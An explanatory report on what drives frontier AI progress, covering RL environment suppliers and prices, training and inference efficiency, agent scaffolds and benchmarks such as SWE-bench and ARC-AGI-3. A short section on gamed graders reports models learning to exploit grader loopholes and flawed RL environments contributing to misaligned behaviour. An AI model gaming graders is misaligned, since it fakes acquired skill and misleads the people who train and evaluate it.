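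Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the connection more carefully on four measures of ability. On three of them, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, the best predictions of later results came from fitting separate linear trends to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch cautions that labs also increased inference compute and used RL more heavily within the same few months, so the trends can't isolate any one cause.

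Labs may also have benefited from RL at different times. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 was the same effect of large-scale RL that OpenAI had seen in 2024. The more common explanation is that coding agents had begun to speed up research. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complicates nostalgebraist's account because it had already gained a lot at constant loss in February 2025. The account therefore works only if the later speed-up came from Anthropic scaling up RL, not from introducing it.

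### The companies that build environments

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies that had started selling RL environments by January 2026. Most had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Some, such as Mechanize, concentrate on software engineering, while others copy websites. Larger data suppliers, including Surge, Mercor and Turing, also sell environments, and their main advantage is that they can quickly find people to write tasks. Labs also build their own environments, and software companies sometimes help build environments around their own products.

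Barber and Denain's interviews and Kourabi and Patel's report give these prices:

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

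Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL. That is usually more than the task itself costs, and a lab that saves $1,000 by using a badly made task may waste more than twice that in training.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments (cited in Barber and Denain). OpenAI is projected to spend around $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, so even a very large environment budget is small by comparison.

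The suppliers' main difficulty is keeping quality high as they produce more. Interviewees said it is fairly easy to find experts but hard to motivate them, check their work and make sure they don't have a language model do it. Good task writers need to know the subject and how people use AI tools, and experience with current models matters more than training in machine learning. One founder said the company's revenue was limited only by how many good tasks it could produce.

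If so, another team that can build good environments probably still adds something to frontier training. Founders have an interest in saying demand is unlimited, but labs' willingness to pay also suggests that demand is strong. Any one supplier may still make little counterfactual difference, because labs can turn to a competitor or do the work themselves. One founder reported "substantially more in-housing".

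Environments also help labs that are behind the frontier. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that such environments played a huge part in the improvement of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. A supplier that sells the same tasks to several labs can both advance the frontier and help other labs catch up. The high price of exclusive rights suggests that labs care whether the tasks they buy also help their competitors.

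### Narrow skills and gamed graders

RL works best where a program can check the answer, so benchmark averages may make its gains look broader than they are. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch's 2026 report rely heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest change would be hard to detect.

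One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to produce but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Models near the frontier also differ in their strengths. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall ECI score in September 2026, at 166, and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. On the software engineering version, it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

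Labs can respond by building environments for more kinds of work. Interviewees expected rapid growth in tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and Kourabi and Patel report rising spending on music, photography and design. Covering more kinds of work would make narrow learning less of a problem for users, but it would also make progress more expensive because each new skill would need its own tasks and graders.

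Gamed graders are a problem for both capability and safety. A model that learns to exploit a grader's loopholes uses up training compute without acquiring the intended skill. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents of misaligned behaviour. But gaming is unlikely to explain the equal-loss results, since the capability scores come from separate benchmarks with their own graders.

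### Pretraining or reinforcement learning?

Pachocki puts more weight on pretraining than Kaplan does. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises Pachocki's supporting figures: log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at values between 0.68 and 0.70.

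Kaplan's examples show how much this account omits. Kaplan argues that if labs limited only pretraining loss, they could keep advancing by applying more RL to smaller models. Part of the disagreement is about that policy, not about how training works. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki's own list of the measure's weaknesses includes progress outside pretraining.

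Pretraining and RL also depend on each other. RL can only reinforce successes the model already produces at least occasionally. If better pretraining raises the pass rate on a hard task from 0.1% to 2%, a task that taught the model almost nothing becomes useful for RL. Part of the gain then appears during RL even though pretraining made it possible.

OpenAI's later models fit this view. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 on Anthropic's index with a loss of 0.761, whereas o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. OpenAI improved both pretraining and post-training between the two models, so we can't tell how much of the 27-point gain came from each. A lab could measure this by applying late-2026 post-training to a pretrained model from 2024 and comparing the result with a current model, but neither company has published such a test.

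METR found no acceleration in capability scores in 2026, although they should have risen faster if RL had kept adding as much as it did in 2025 and better pretraining had added further gains. One possible explanation is that RL on the old base was running into diminishing returns, and better pretraining helped keep progress at the same rate.

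## Does making hardware and inference more efficient move the frontier?

Faster inference lowers the cost of serving customers and speeds up reinforcement learning. Most of the measured gains from efficiency work are modest, from a few percent to a factor of about two. But without this work, labs couldn't run their largest training jobs.

### Getting more work out of each chip

Chip makers advertise a peak speed in FLOP per second, but a training run achieves only a fraction of it, called utilisation. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Engineers reduce this waiting by splitting the model and the training text across the cluster so that each chip can calculate while its next data are on the way. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks labs have to work hard just to hold utilisation steady, because chips keep getting faster and clusters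 keep growing.

Engineers can also use lower-precision arithmetic. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the 8-bit numbers take up half the memory. Lower precision increases rounding error, which can make training unstable, so engineers usually keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

Other work reduces the movement of data inside a chip. In attention, the model compares each token with the earlier ones. A simple program writes the whole table of comparisons to the chip's main memory, then reads it back for the next step. For a 100,000-token text, a full table has ten billion entries. FlashAttention, a method from 2022, produces the same result while moving far less data. It works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory next to the processor and never stores the whole table.

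This is an example of kernel fusion, which combines several kernels (small programs that run on the chip) into one. *ScaleFold* (2024), a paper on speeding up training of the protein model AlphaFold, found that attention took 34% of each training step and made attention considerably faster with a fused kernel based on FlashAttention. According to Byrnes, the original FlashAttention made some training setups three times as fast and helped others less.

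Memory per token matters most for long texts. While a Transformer generates text, it keeps a set of numbers for every earlier token, the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers at two bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.6 MB per token

At 100,000 tokens the cache takes up 262 GB, more than three H100s can hold. Multi-query attention lets all 64 heads share one set of keys and values, which cuts the cache to about 4 GB but makes the model somewhat worse. Later designs recovered most of the lost quality while keeping the cache small, by sharing keys and values within groups of heads or by storing a compressed version of them. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei counts better management of this cache among the real innovations in DeepSeek-V3.

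### Generating text for many requests at once

Inference has two phases, as *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) explains. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time.

Decoding uses chips inefficiently because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every token. If the parameters take up 70 GB and the chip can read 3.5 TB per second, each token takes at least 20 milliseconds, which limits the chip to 50 tokens per second however fast its arithmetic is. Batching lets the chip use each read of the parameters for many requests at once. A batch of 100 could produce up to 5,000 tokens per second, if the chip has enough memory for 100 caches and its arithmetic can keep up.

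Memory management affects speed. Older systems reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for each request, large enough for the longest answer it might need, and most of that memory stayed empty. vLLM, an open-source inference program, allocates memory in small blocks as each answer grows, much as an operating system does for ordinary programs. More requests then fit on a chip, so batches can be larger.

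Speculative decoding produces several tokens each time the large model's parameters are read. A small, fast model drafts, say, the next four tokens, and the large model checks all four at once. If the large model accepts three and corrects the fourth, it has produced four tokens in a single pass. The standard rule for accepting drafts keeps the quality of the output the same.

### More rollouts

RL systems generate rollouts with the same inference engines that companies use to serve customers, according to Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. How much a faster engine helps depends on the share of training time that goes into generation. Amdahl's law gives the overall effect:

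overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of time spent on the part that engineers improve, and s is the factor by which they speed it up. If generation takes 70% of the time and they double its speed, the whole process runs 1 / (0.3 + 0.35), or 1.54, times as fast.

Gholipour and colleagues measured the share on data from a production service, for both ordinary answers and longer reasoning. *SRT* (2026) reports an average over four RL algorithms on a small model, and *SortedRL* (2026) gives a figure for answers of up to about 16,000 tokens. *History Rhymes* (2025) covers a mathematics model and a coding model with the same length limit. The last two columns show the results of applying Amdahl's law to each share.

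| Measurement | Share of RL time spent generating | Overall speed-up if generation is twice as fast | Overall speed-up if generation took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues, ordinary answers | 49% | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| Gholipour and colleagues, longer reasoning | 58% | 1.41 | 2.4 |
| *SRT* | 65% | 1.48 | 2.9 |
| *SortedRL* | 70% | 1.54 | 3.3 |
| *History Rhymes*, coding | 84% | 1.72 | 6.3 |
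| *History Rhymes*, mathematics | 91% | 1.83 | 11.1 |

The share grows with answer length, and *History Rhymes* puts it above 95% for answers of 32,000 tokens or more. Frontier labs train agents on long tasks, so their shares may well be near the top of this range. But an agent also spends time waiting for tests to run or websites to load, and faster decoding doesn't shorten those waits.

Engineers may also struggle to double the speed of generation in RL. The model usually can't update until the longest rollout in the batch has finished, so a few very long answers leave many chips idle. *RollPacker* (2025) tries to reduce this idle time. Speculative decoding is also harder in RL. *NgramRL* (2026) points out that training already fills the chips' memory, leaving little room for a draft model, and that the large model changes at every step, so a fixed draft model becomes outdated.

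*SRT* and *NgramRL* get around this by drafting from the model's earlier answers to the same prompt. That works only if prompts repeat, but *Fast LLM Post-training* says that training typically uses each prompt just once or twice.

Faster rollouts can harm learning. Gholipour and colleagues warn that the inference engine and the training engine may assign different probabilities to the same tokens, which distorts the updates. They compared 80 methods, some of which reduce the compute needed to generate each rollout, while others reduce the number of rollouts a model needs. Only 12 reported both gains. Doubling tokens per second is therefore weak evidence that a model reaches a given ability in half the time.

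### Longer reasoning, synthetic data and freed chips

Cheaper inference also makes longer reasoning affordable for each answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined posted prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on benchmarks. The price per token generally fell, but the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

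Holding the cost of running the test constant removed about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond among the models with the best combinations of price and score. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software engineering. Among models that had set a new GPQA record, the effect disappeared, but there were only seven of those. Higher spending on inference therefore probably contributed to some of the gains, though the regression can't separate the effects of longer reasoning and larger models.

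Synthetic data generation uses inference in a similar way. By the usual approximation, generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. But suppose decoding achieves only a tenth of the utilisation of training. Generating a token then takes over three times as much chip time as training on it. If the lab keeps one answer in ten, generating each token it keeps takes more than 30 times as much. Doubling the speed of generation would let the lab produce twice as much data, or the same amount selected more strictly.

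The most direct way for efficiency to move the frontier is to serve customers with fewer chips and give the rest to research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third estimated to have gone to serving customers. Suppose the share is 30% and engineers make serving twice as efficient. That frees 15% of all compute, so the amount available for research and training rises from 70% to 85% of the total, an increase of 21%.

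That is a large gain for one engineering project but small next to the growth in the company's compute spending. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the third-quarter bill at nearly $10 billion. A budget that quadruples every year grows by 21% in about seven weeks. The gain could also be smaller in practice, because a company with cheaper inference may cut its prices or raise its usage limits, and the extra demand would use the freed chips. The share of compute spending that goes to serving customers has also been falling. Figures that Epoch AI took from press reports imply that it was about 40% at Anthropic in 2025.

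### AlphaEvolve and the limits of a faster kernel

A large efficiency gain in one component can have little effect overall. In Google's AlphaEvolve system, Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

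By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have shortened training by only about 5%. AlphaEvolve's other results at Google include a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources and a speed-up of up to 32.5% for a FlashAttention kernel.

A 1% saving on compute would be worth almost $400 million a year to Anthropic at its late 2026 rate of spending. But if a lab used a 1% saving to train a model slightly longer, the improvement would be too small to detect on a benchmark.

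Much larger gains are possible where engineers have done less tuning. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes AI-written kernels for recommendation models that ran 1.2 to 17 times as fast as versions in PyTorch, a standard programming library.

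*KernelShift* (2026) compared AI agents' code with existing code that had been tuned to different degrees. On Arm processors, the best agents' code ran 1.56 to 2.74 times as fast as three open-source collections. Against six kernels from a specialised vendor library, the best agent averaged only 0.70 times the library's speed. These were ordinary processors rather than AI chips, but the same pattern probably holds at frontier labs, which have strong reasons to tune the code that uses the most compute. Leading labs have less left to gain than outside companies, which can gain a lot by catching up with good engineering.

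### Small savings and larger runs

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small, GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible. Gundlach estimated that the changes that didn't reduce the number of operations together made training only about 1.1 times as fast. However, the starting code from 2024 already used FlashAttention and kernel fusion, so contestants had little left to gain from such changes.

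To include earlier gains, Gundlach compared the largest GPT-2 model with Karpathy's 2024 replication. The original cost about $50,000 to train. Dividing by 11 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer operations gives roughly $1,500. Karpathy paid $672, which leaves a factor of about 2.25 for better use of the chips, or 18% a year.

This remainder is very sensitive to the inputs. It would be 2.5 with a hardware factor of 10, and 1.9 with the lower published estimate of GPT-2's cost, $43,000. The number of times OpenAI trained on its dataset is a bigger uncertainty. Gundlach assumed ten, but some sources suggest 20 or more, and at 20 the remainder falls below 1, which would mean that engineers had become worse at using chips. We can safely conclude only that the gain from using chips better was probably much smaller than the gain from cheaper hardware.

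Gundlach argues that labs invest so much in this work because much of it makes larger models possible, which a comparison at GPT-2's size can't show. A model that size, with 1.5 billion parameters, fits easily on one modern chip. A frontier model has to run across many chips, and the time they spend exchanging data limits how large it can usefully be. Long contexts pose a similar problem. Byrnes thinks the original Transformer would need so much memory on long texts that chip utilisation would fall almost to zero.

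I find this reply convincing. A lab with ten times as many chips gets very little from them if most sit idle, so some of the progress that earlier estimates credit to computing power depended on this engineering. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes the related point that access to a lot of compute doesn't guarantee a powerful model, because using it well takes skilled researchers. But I can't tell from the reply how much further the frontier moves when a lab that can already run large jobs adds another efficiency engineer.

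### Amodei's fourfold figure and double counting

Amodei's guess of about fourfold progress a year is much higher than Gundlach's estimate. In 2020, Amodei's team published a figure of about 1.68-fold a year, but he later wrote that progress had probably sped up since then and that the 2020 figure left out efficiency and hardware.

Byrnes doesn't believe that efficiency engineering can explain much of a fourfold yearly gain for long. Over seven years, that rate would give a total gain of about 16,000-fold, and Byrnes thinks Amodei's claim implies at least 3,000-fold even if progress was slower at first. But a lab at 40% utilisation can gain at most a factor of 2.5 by raising it, and lower precision can't reduce a number to less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that optimisation might make a careless early program 20 times as fast, and a program that engineers have already worked on for months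 perhaps 3 times as fast. A new generation of chips creates more optimisation work, but much of it only restores the lab's previous utilisation.

This is where double counting can occur. In one of Byrnes's examples, a company trains at 60% utilisation, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to connect. Its engineers then bring utilisation back up to 60%. If the company bought three times as many chips, the correct calculation is:

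3 × (40/60) × (60/40) = 3

Multiplying the threefold growth in chips by the engineers' 1.5-fold improvement gives 4.5, which is too high because it leaves out the earlier loss. A similar mistake can happen when a new chip supports lower-precision arithmetic and engineers adapt the training code to use it. The gain already appears in the chip's higher peak speed, so it shouldn't also count as algorithmic progress.

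Byrnes is right about the arithmetic, but Amodei may not have made this mistake. He says that new hardware shifts the curve in the same way as new ideas, and his examples are in dollars, such as reaching a given score for $5 million instead of $10 million. If fourfold is the yearly improvement per dollar, it can be multiplied by growth in spending without double counting. Multiplying it by growth in chips or FLOP would count hardware improvements twice. Taking out a 30% yearly improvement in hardware would leave about threefold for everything else.

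The engineers' work in the first example also increased the company's useful compute. Without it, the company would have had twice as much as before, instead of three times as much. The work therefore gave the company 1.5 times the useful compute it would otherwise have had, even though it added nothing to the growth in utilisation.

### Why inference gets about three times cheaper each year

The cost of a given level of ability has fallen faster than chip utilisation could have improved. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on competition mathematics. To reduce the influence of profit margins, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can offer. After they adjusted for cheaper hardware, the price of these models fell about 3-fold a year on both benchmarks.

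The 90% confidence interval for GPQA is wide, from 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate covers only models that offered the best score for their price when they appeared. Across all open-weight models, the hardware-adjusted cost of a given GPQA score didn't fall. The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large, because the team assumed that costs fall by 30% a year, whereas the Epoch AI estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year. Correcting this would raise the estimate from 3.2 to about 3.5.

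The price data partly fit Byrnes's view that distillation from improving large models explains most of the fall in prices. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues suggest distillation and mixture-of-experts models as possible reasons.

Developers can also make inference cheaper by overtraining, which means training a small model on much more text than would be best if training were the only cost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Overtraining therefore moves some of the cost from users to the developer.

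Nobody has measured these causes separately. The price data cover only 19 months, and a threefold yearly fall compounds to about sixfold over that period. Better batching and memory management could account for much of that fall without reaching any limit, so the data don't establish that distillation is the main cause.

The threefold rate is close to estimates of pretraining progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats this as a sign that both measure the same underlying trend, while Byrnes thinks it is a coincidence between different processes. The confidence interval is so wide that the match is weak evidence for a common cause.

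If Byrnes is right, the fall in prices is mostly a result of frontier progress. Labs would still benefit, since they can use cheap small models to filter data or grade rollouts. But adding the threefold fall to estimates of training progress would count the same improvement in the best models twice.

### Does open-source inference software help frontier labs?

Programs such as vLLM probably help other organisations more than they help the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. Much of the benefit from free inference software therefore goes to companies that run open-weight models, and to universities and smaller labs that use it for RL. The best closed models still lead at the highest scores, but Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that open-weight models offered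 the best value at low and middle prices.

Frontier labs can also use published methods. Amodei expected both American and Chinese labs to apply DeepSeek's efficiency innovations to much larger training runs, unless they had already discovered them. He said companies spend such savings on smarter models instead of cutting their budgets. Google's work on a FlashAttention kernel shows that a frontier lab will adopt and improve a method developed elsewhere.

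The largest labs have their own efficiency engineers, and Google trains Gemini on its own chips, so code written for Nvidia chips may need a lot of adaptation. An open-source contributor is most likely to affect the frontier by publishing a method that the labs have missed. FlashAttention may have been such a method in 2022. A 10% improvement to vLLM mainly lowers costs for the companies that already use it.

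## Do agent scaffolds, shared tools and benchmarks move the frontier?

Changing the scaffold can triple a model's benchmark score without changing the model. The largest recent gains came from fixing setups that limited the model's performance. Labs have trained many earlier scaffold techniques into their models. Public benchmarks can steer frontier research, but a model's scores may rise faster than its usefulness.

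### One coding task, step by step

Django, a widely used framework for building websites, once had a small flaw. Its login code could query the database even when it had no username to look for. This bug is one of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. A language model can only produce text, so it needs a scaffold to work on the project's files. A typical run might go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, some instructions and a list of tools, such as one for running commands and one for editing files.
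2. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that requests a search for the login code.
3. The scaffold runs the search in an isolated copy of the project and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model asks to read the file it found, then requests an edit that ends the login attempt at once if the username or password is missing.
5. The model asks to run some tests. If one fails, the scaffold returns the error message and the model tries again.
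6. The model declares that it has finished, and the scaffold passes the changed code to the grader.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes the human developer's fix, which added just two lines. The grader runs tests the model hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others check that everything else still works.

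The scaffold also manages the model's memory. Each request must include whatever the model needs to know about its earlier work, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. On a long task, the scaffold therefore has to drop or summarise part of the history.

### The early estimate

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues collected published results for techniques that improve an already trained model, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and small amounts of fine-tuning. They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Most gains were above 5 and many were above 20. Fine-tuning, where a technique needed it, typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

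Their best-measured scaffold was LATS, an agent that explores several possible solutions and learns from failed attempts. It had a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, compared with showing the model a few solved examples. But it made inference about 80 times as expensive. Two other scaffolds had too little data to calculate a gain.

These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. Each gain also applies to particular benchmarks, whereas extra training compute tends to help with almost everything.

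Later models have absorbed several of these techniques. Asking a model to think step by step improved its results on many benchmarks as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute would have, but reasoning models now do this without being asked. Labs also now routinely train models to use tools. In an early example, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on factual, mathematical and date questions, although GPT-3 had taken over 20 times as much compute to train. Multiplying a 2026 model's effective compute by the 2023 gains would therefore count some of them twice.

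### The same model in different scaffolds

Scaffolds still made a large difference to coding in 2024. OpenAI reported that year that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold, which mainly retrieved relevant files, to 28.3% with a more elaborate one.

The difference was much smaller in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). METR compared Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models, with the two general-purpose scaffolds it normally uses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals.

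To allow for chance, METR repeatedly resampled the results and recalculated each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million to check whether the limit was holding it back, but the estimated time horizon barely changed. The test may still underestimate the commercial products, because their developers designed them for people who check in and give feedback, and METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

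### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows the opposite result. It is a set of puzzle games that a model must learn to play without instructions, and the score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, uses a plain standard setup so that it can compare models from different companies fairly.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified two problems with this setup. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many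 tokens.

ARC Prize now reports results from both its standard setup and a "provider adapter" that uses the model provider's own memory features. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives that model's September 2026 results. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the figures for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and for GPT-6.2 Astra, which in November became the first model to reach 100%.

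| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (hidden games) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 35.2% in the standard setup and 96.7% with the adapter. At maximum effort, it scored only 62.7% in the standard setup.

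The adapter didn't change the model's parameters, so it mostly revealed an ability the model already had. But the standard setup, which lets a model keep notes, also tests a real ability. ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in that setup with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Faisal.

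Scaffolds that let the model write and run its own programs are harder to classify. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra such a scaffold, the model built maze solvers, planners and small libraries for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A search program can try thousands of moves that the model would otherwise have to reason through in text, so the scaffold adds to what the system can do, even though the model had to write the program.

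Outside developers can also achieve very large gains. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 achieved that score using the developer's own open-source scaffold, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This comparison is less reliable than ARC Prize's because a company that promotes the scaffold ran the test that produced the higher score.

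The ARC-AGI-3 and METR results are compatible. METR's simple scaffolds already gave the models what they needed for most tasks, so a more elaborate product added little. ARC-AGI-3's standard setup withheld information that OpenAI's models had learned to rely on. Improving a scaffold may therefore help a great deal when the model lacks something it needs, and much less after that.

### Are scaffold gains temporary?

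A scaffold becomes unnecessary if labs train its behaviour into the next model. This has happened with step-by-step prompting, and METR's results suggest it has also happened with much of the elaborate planning that older agents needed. New models can also make up for a poor scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup five weeks after OpenAI published a score of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in an adapted setup, though the two models played different sets of games.

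Memory is a partial exception. The gap between the two setups has persisted, at 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 for GPT-6 Astra and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says it trains its models with the same handling of reasoning and long conversations that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, so training made the models better at using this memory system, but they still need one.

Labs now develop models and scaffolds together. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company updated the Codex scaffold when it released that model, and the new combination completed computer tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol product. Such work counts towards the frontier if that means what a model can do in its best setup, but most of it happens inside the labs.

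It is less clear whether outsiders sped up the training of these behaviours. They probably didn't in the ARC-AGI-3 case, because OpenAI already used both memory settings in its own products. ReAct is more likely to have done so. Researchers at Princeton and Google published it in 2022, and simple agents still use the same basic loop. But the idea is easy to test and fairly obvious once a model can use tools, so other researchers would probably have found it within months.

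An outside scaffold could have a larger effect if a lab used it during reinforcement learning. Like better pretraining, a scaffold that helps a model search its own history more effectively might let the model solve a very hard task often enough to learn from it, and so help create new ability. The winning paper in the 2026 ARC Prize proposed a scaffold that keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search the record with code. It's too early to know whether any lab will train a model with it.

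### Shared tools

Frontier labs also build on software that anyone can use. PyTorch, which began at Meta, lets researchers describe a model in a few lines of code. The library works out how each parameter should change during training and runs the calculations on the chips. OpenAI made PyTorch its standard in January 2020 and said the switch had cut the time to try some research ideas from weeks to days.

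That is direct evidence that a frontier lab benefited from a shared tool, but it's only one company's account of one area of research. It also doesn't show that the lab needed PyTorch. Google trains Gemini with its own library, JAX, and a lab with thousands of engineers could switch libraries or write a replacement. Without PyTorch, the frontier might have advanced somewhat more slowly in the early 2020s. A small improvement to the library today probably matters more to universities and start-ups, which can't afford to build their own, than to frontier labs.

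Evaluation software saves work in a similar way. METR ran its scaffold comparison on Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and used existing adapters for Claude Code and Codex with only minor changes. This shows that independent evaluators depend on shared tools, but it is weak evidence about the labs, which have their own internal tests.

Bugs and upgrades in scaffolds and scoring code can look like changes in the models. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026, so someone comparing scores from before and after the upgrade could mistake its effect for an improvement in the model.

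### How SWE-bench became a target

A benchmark gives researchers a score to improve and a way to compare themselves with rivals. SWE-bench did this for coding agents. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago built it in 2023 from real bug reports and fixes in 12 open-source Python projects. The best model they tested, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the problems.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaner version of SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems and kept 500. OpenAI wanted the benchmark partly for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, because a model that can do software engineering alone might also act autonomously in harmful ways. Developers soon routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when announcing new models. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months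 earlier.

SWE-bench also provided a template for training tasks. The SWE-rebench project uses the same basic method to make tasks for reinforcement learning. This is probably the most direct way SWE-bench moved the frontier, since labs could train on thousands of similar problems.

Even without SWE-bench, labs would surely have worked on coding, because customers pay for it and it speeds up the labs' own research. The benchmark more likely influenced which coding skills they improved first, and it favoured small, well-tested repairs to Python projects.

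The evidence of redirected effort is clearer for the first ARC-AGI benchmark, which had much less commercial value. ARC Prize (2024) reported that at least seven well-funded start-ups had changed their priorities to work on it, and that several large companies had told the organisers they had started internal projects. The organisers have an interest in showing that their contest matters, and these reports don't show how much the resulting work improved frontier models.

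### Better at the test than at the work

Benchmarks can also send research in the wrong direction. OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the leading models had little left to gain by writing better code.

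Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. When prompted with hints, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of the original problems or fixes from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

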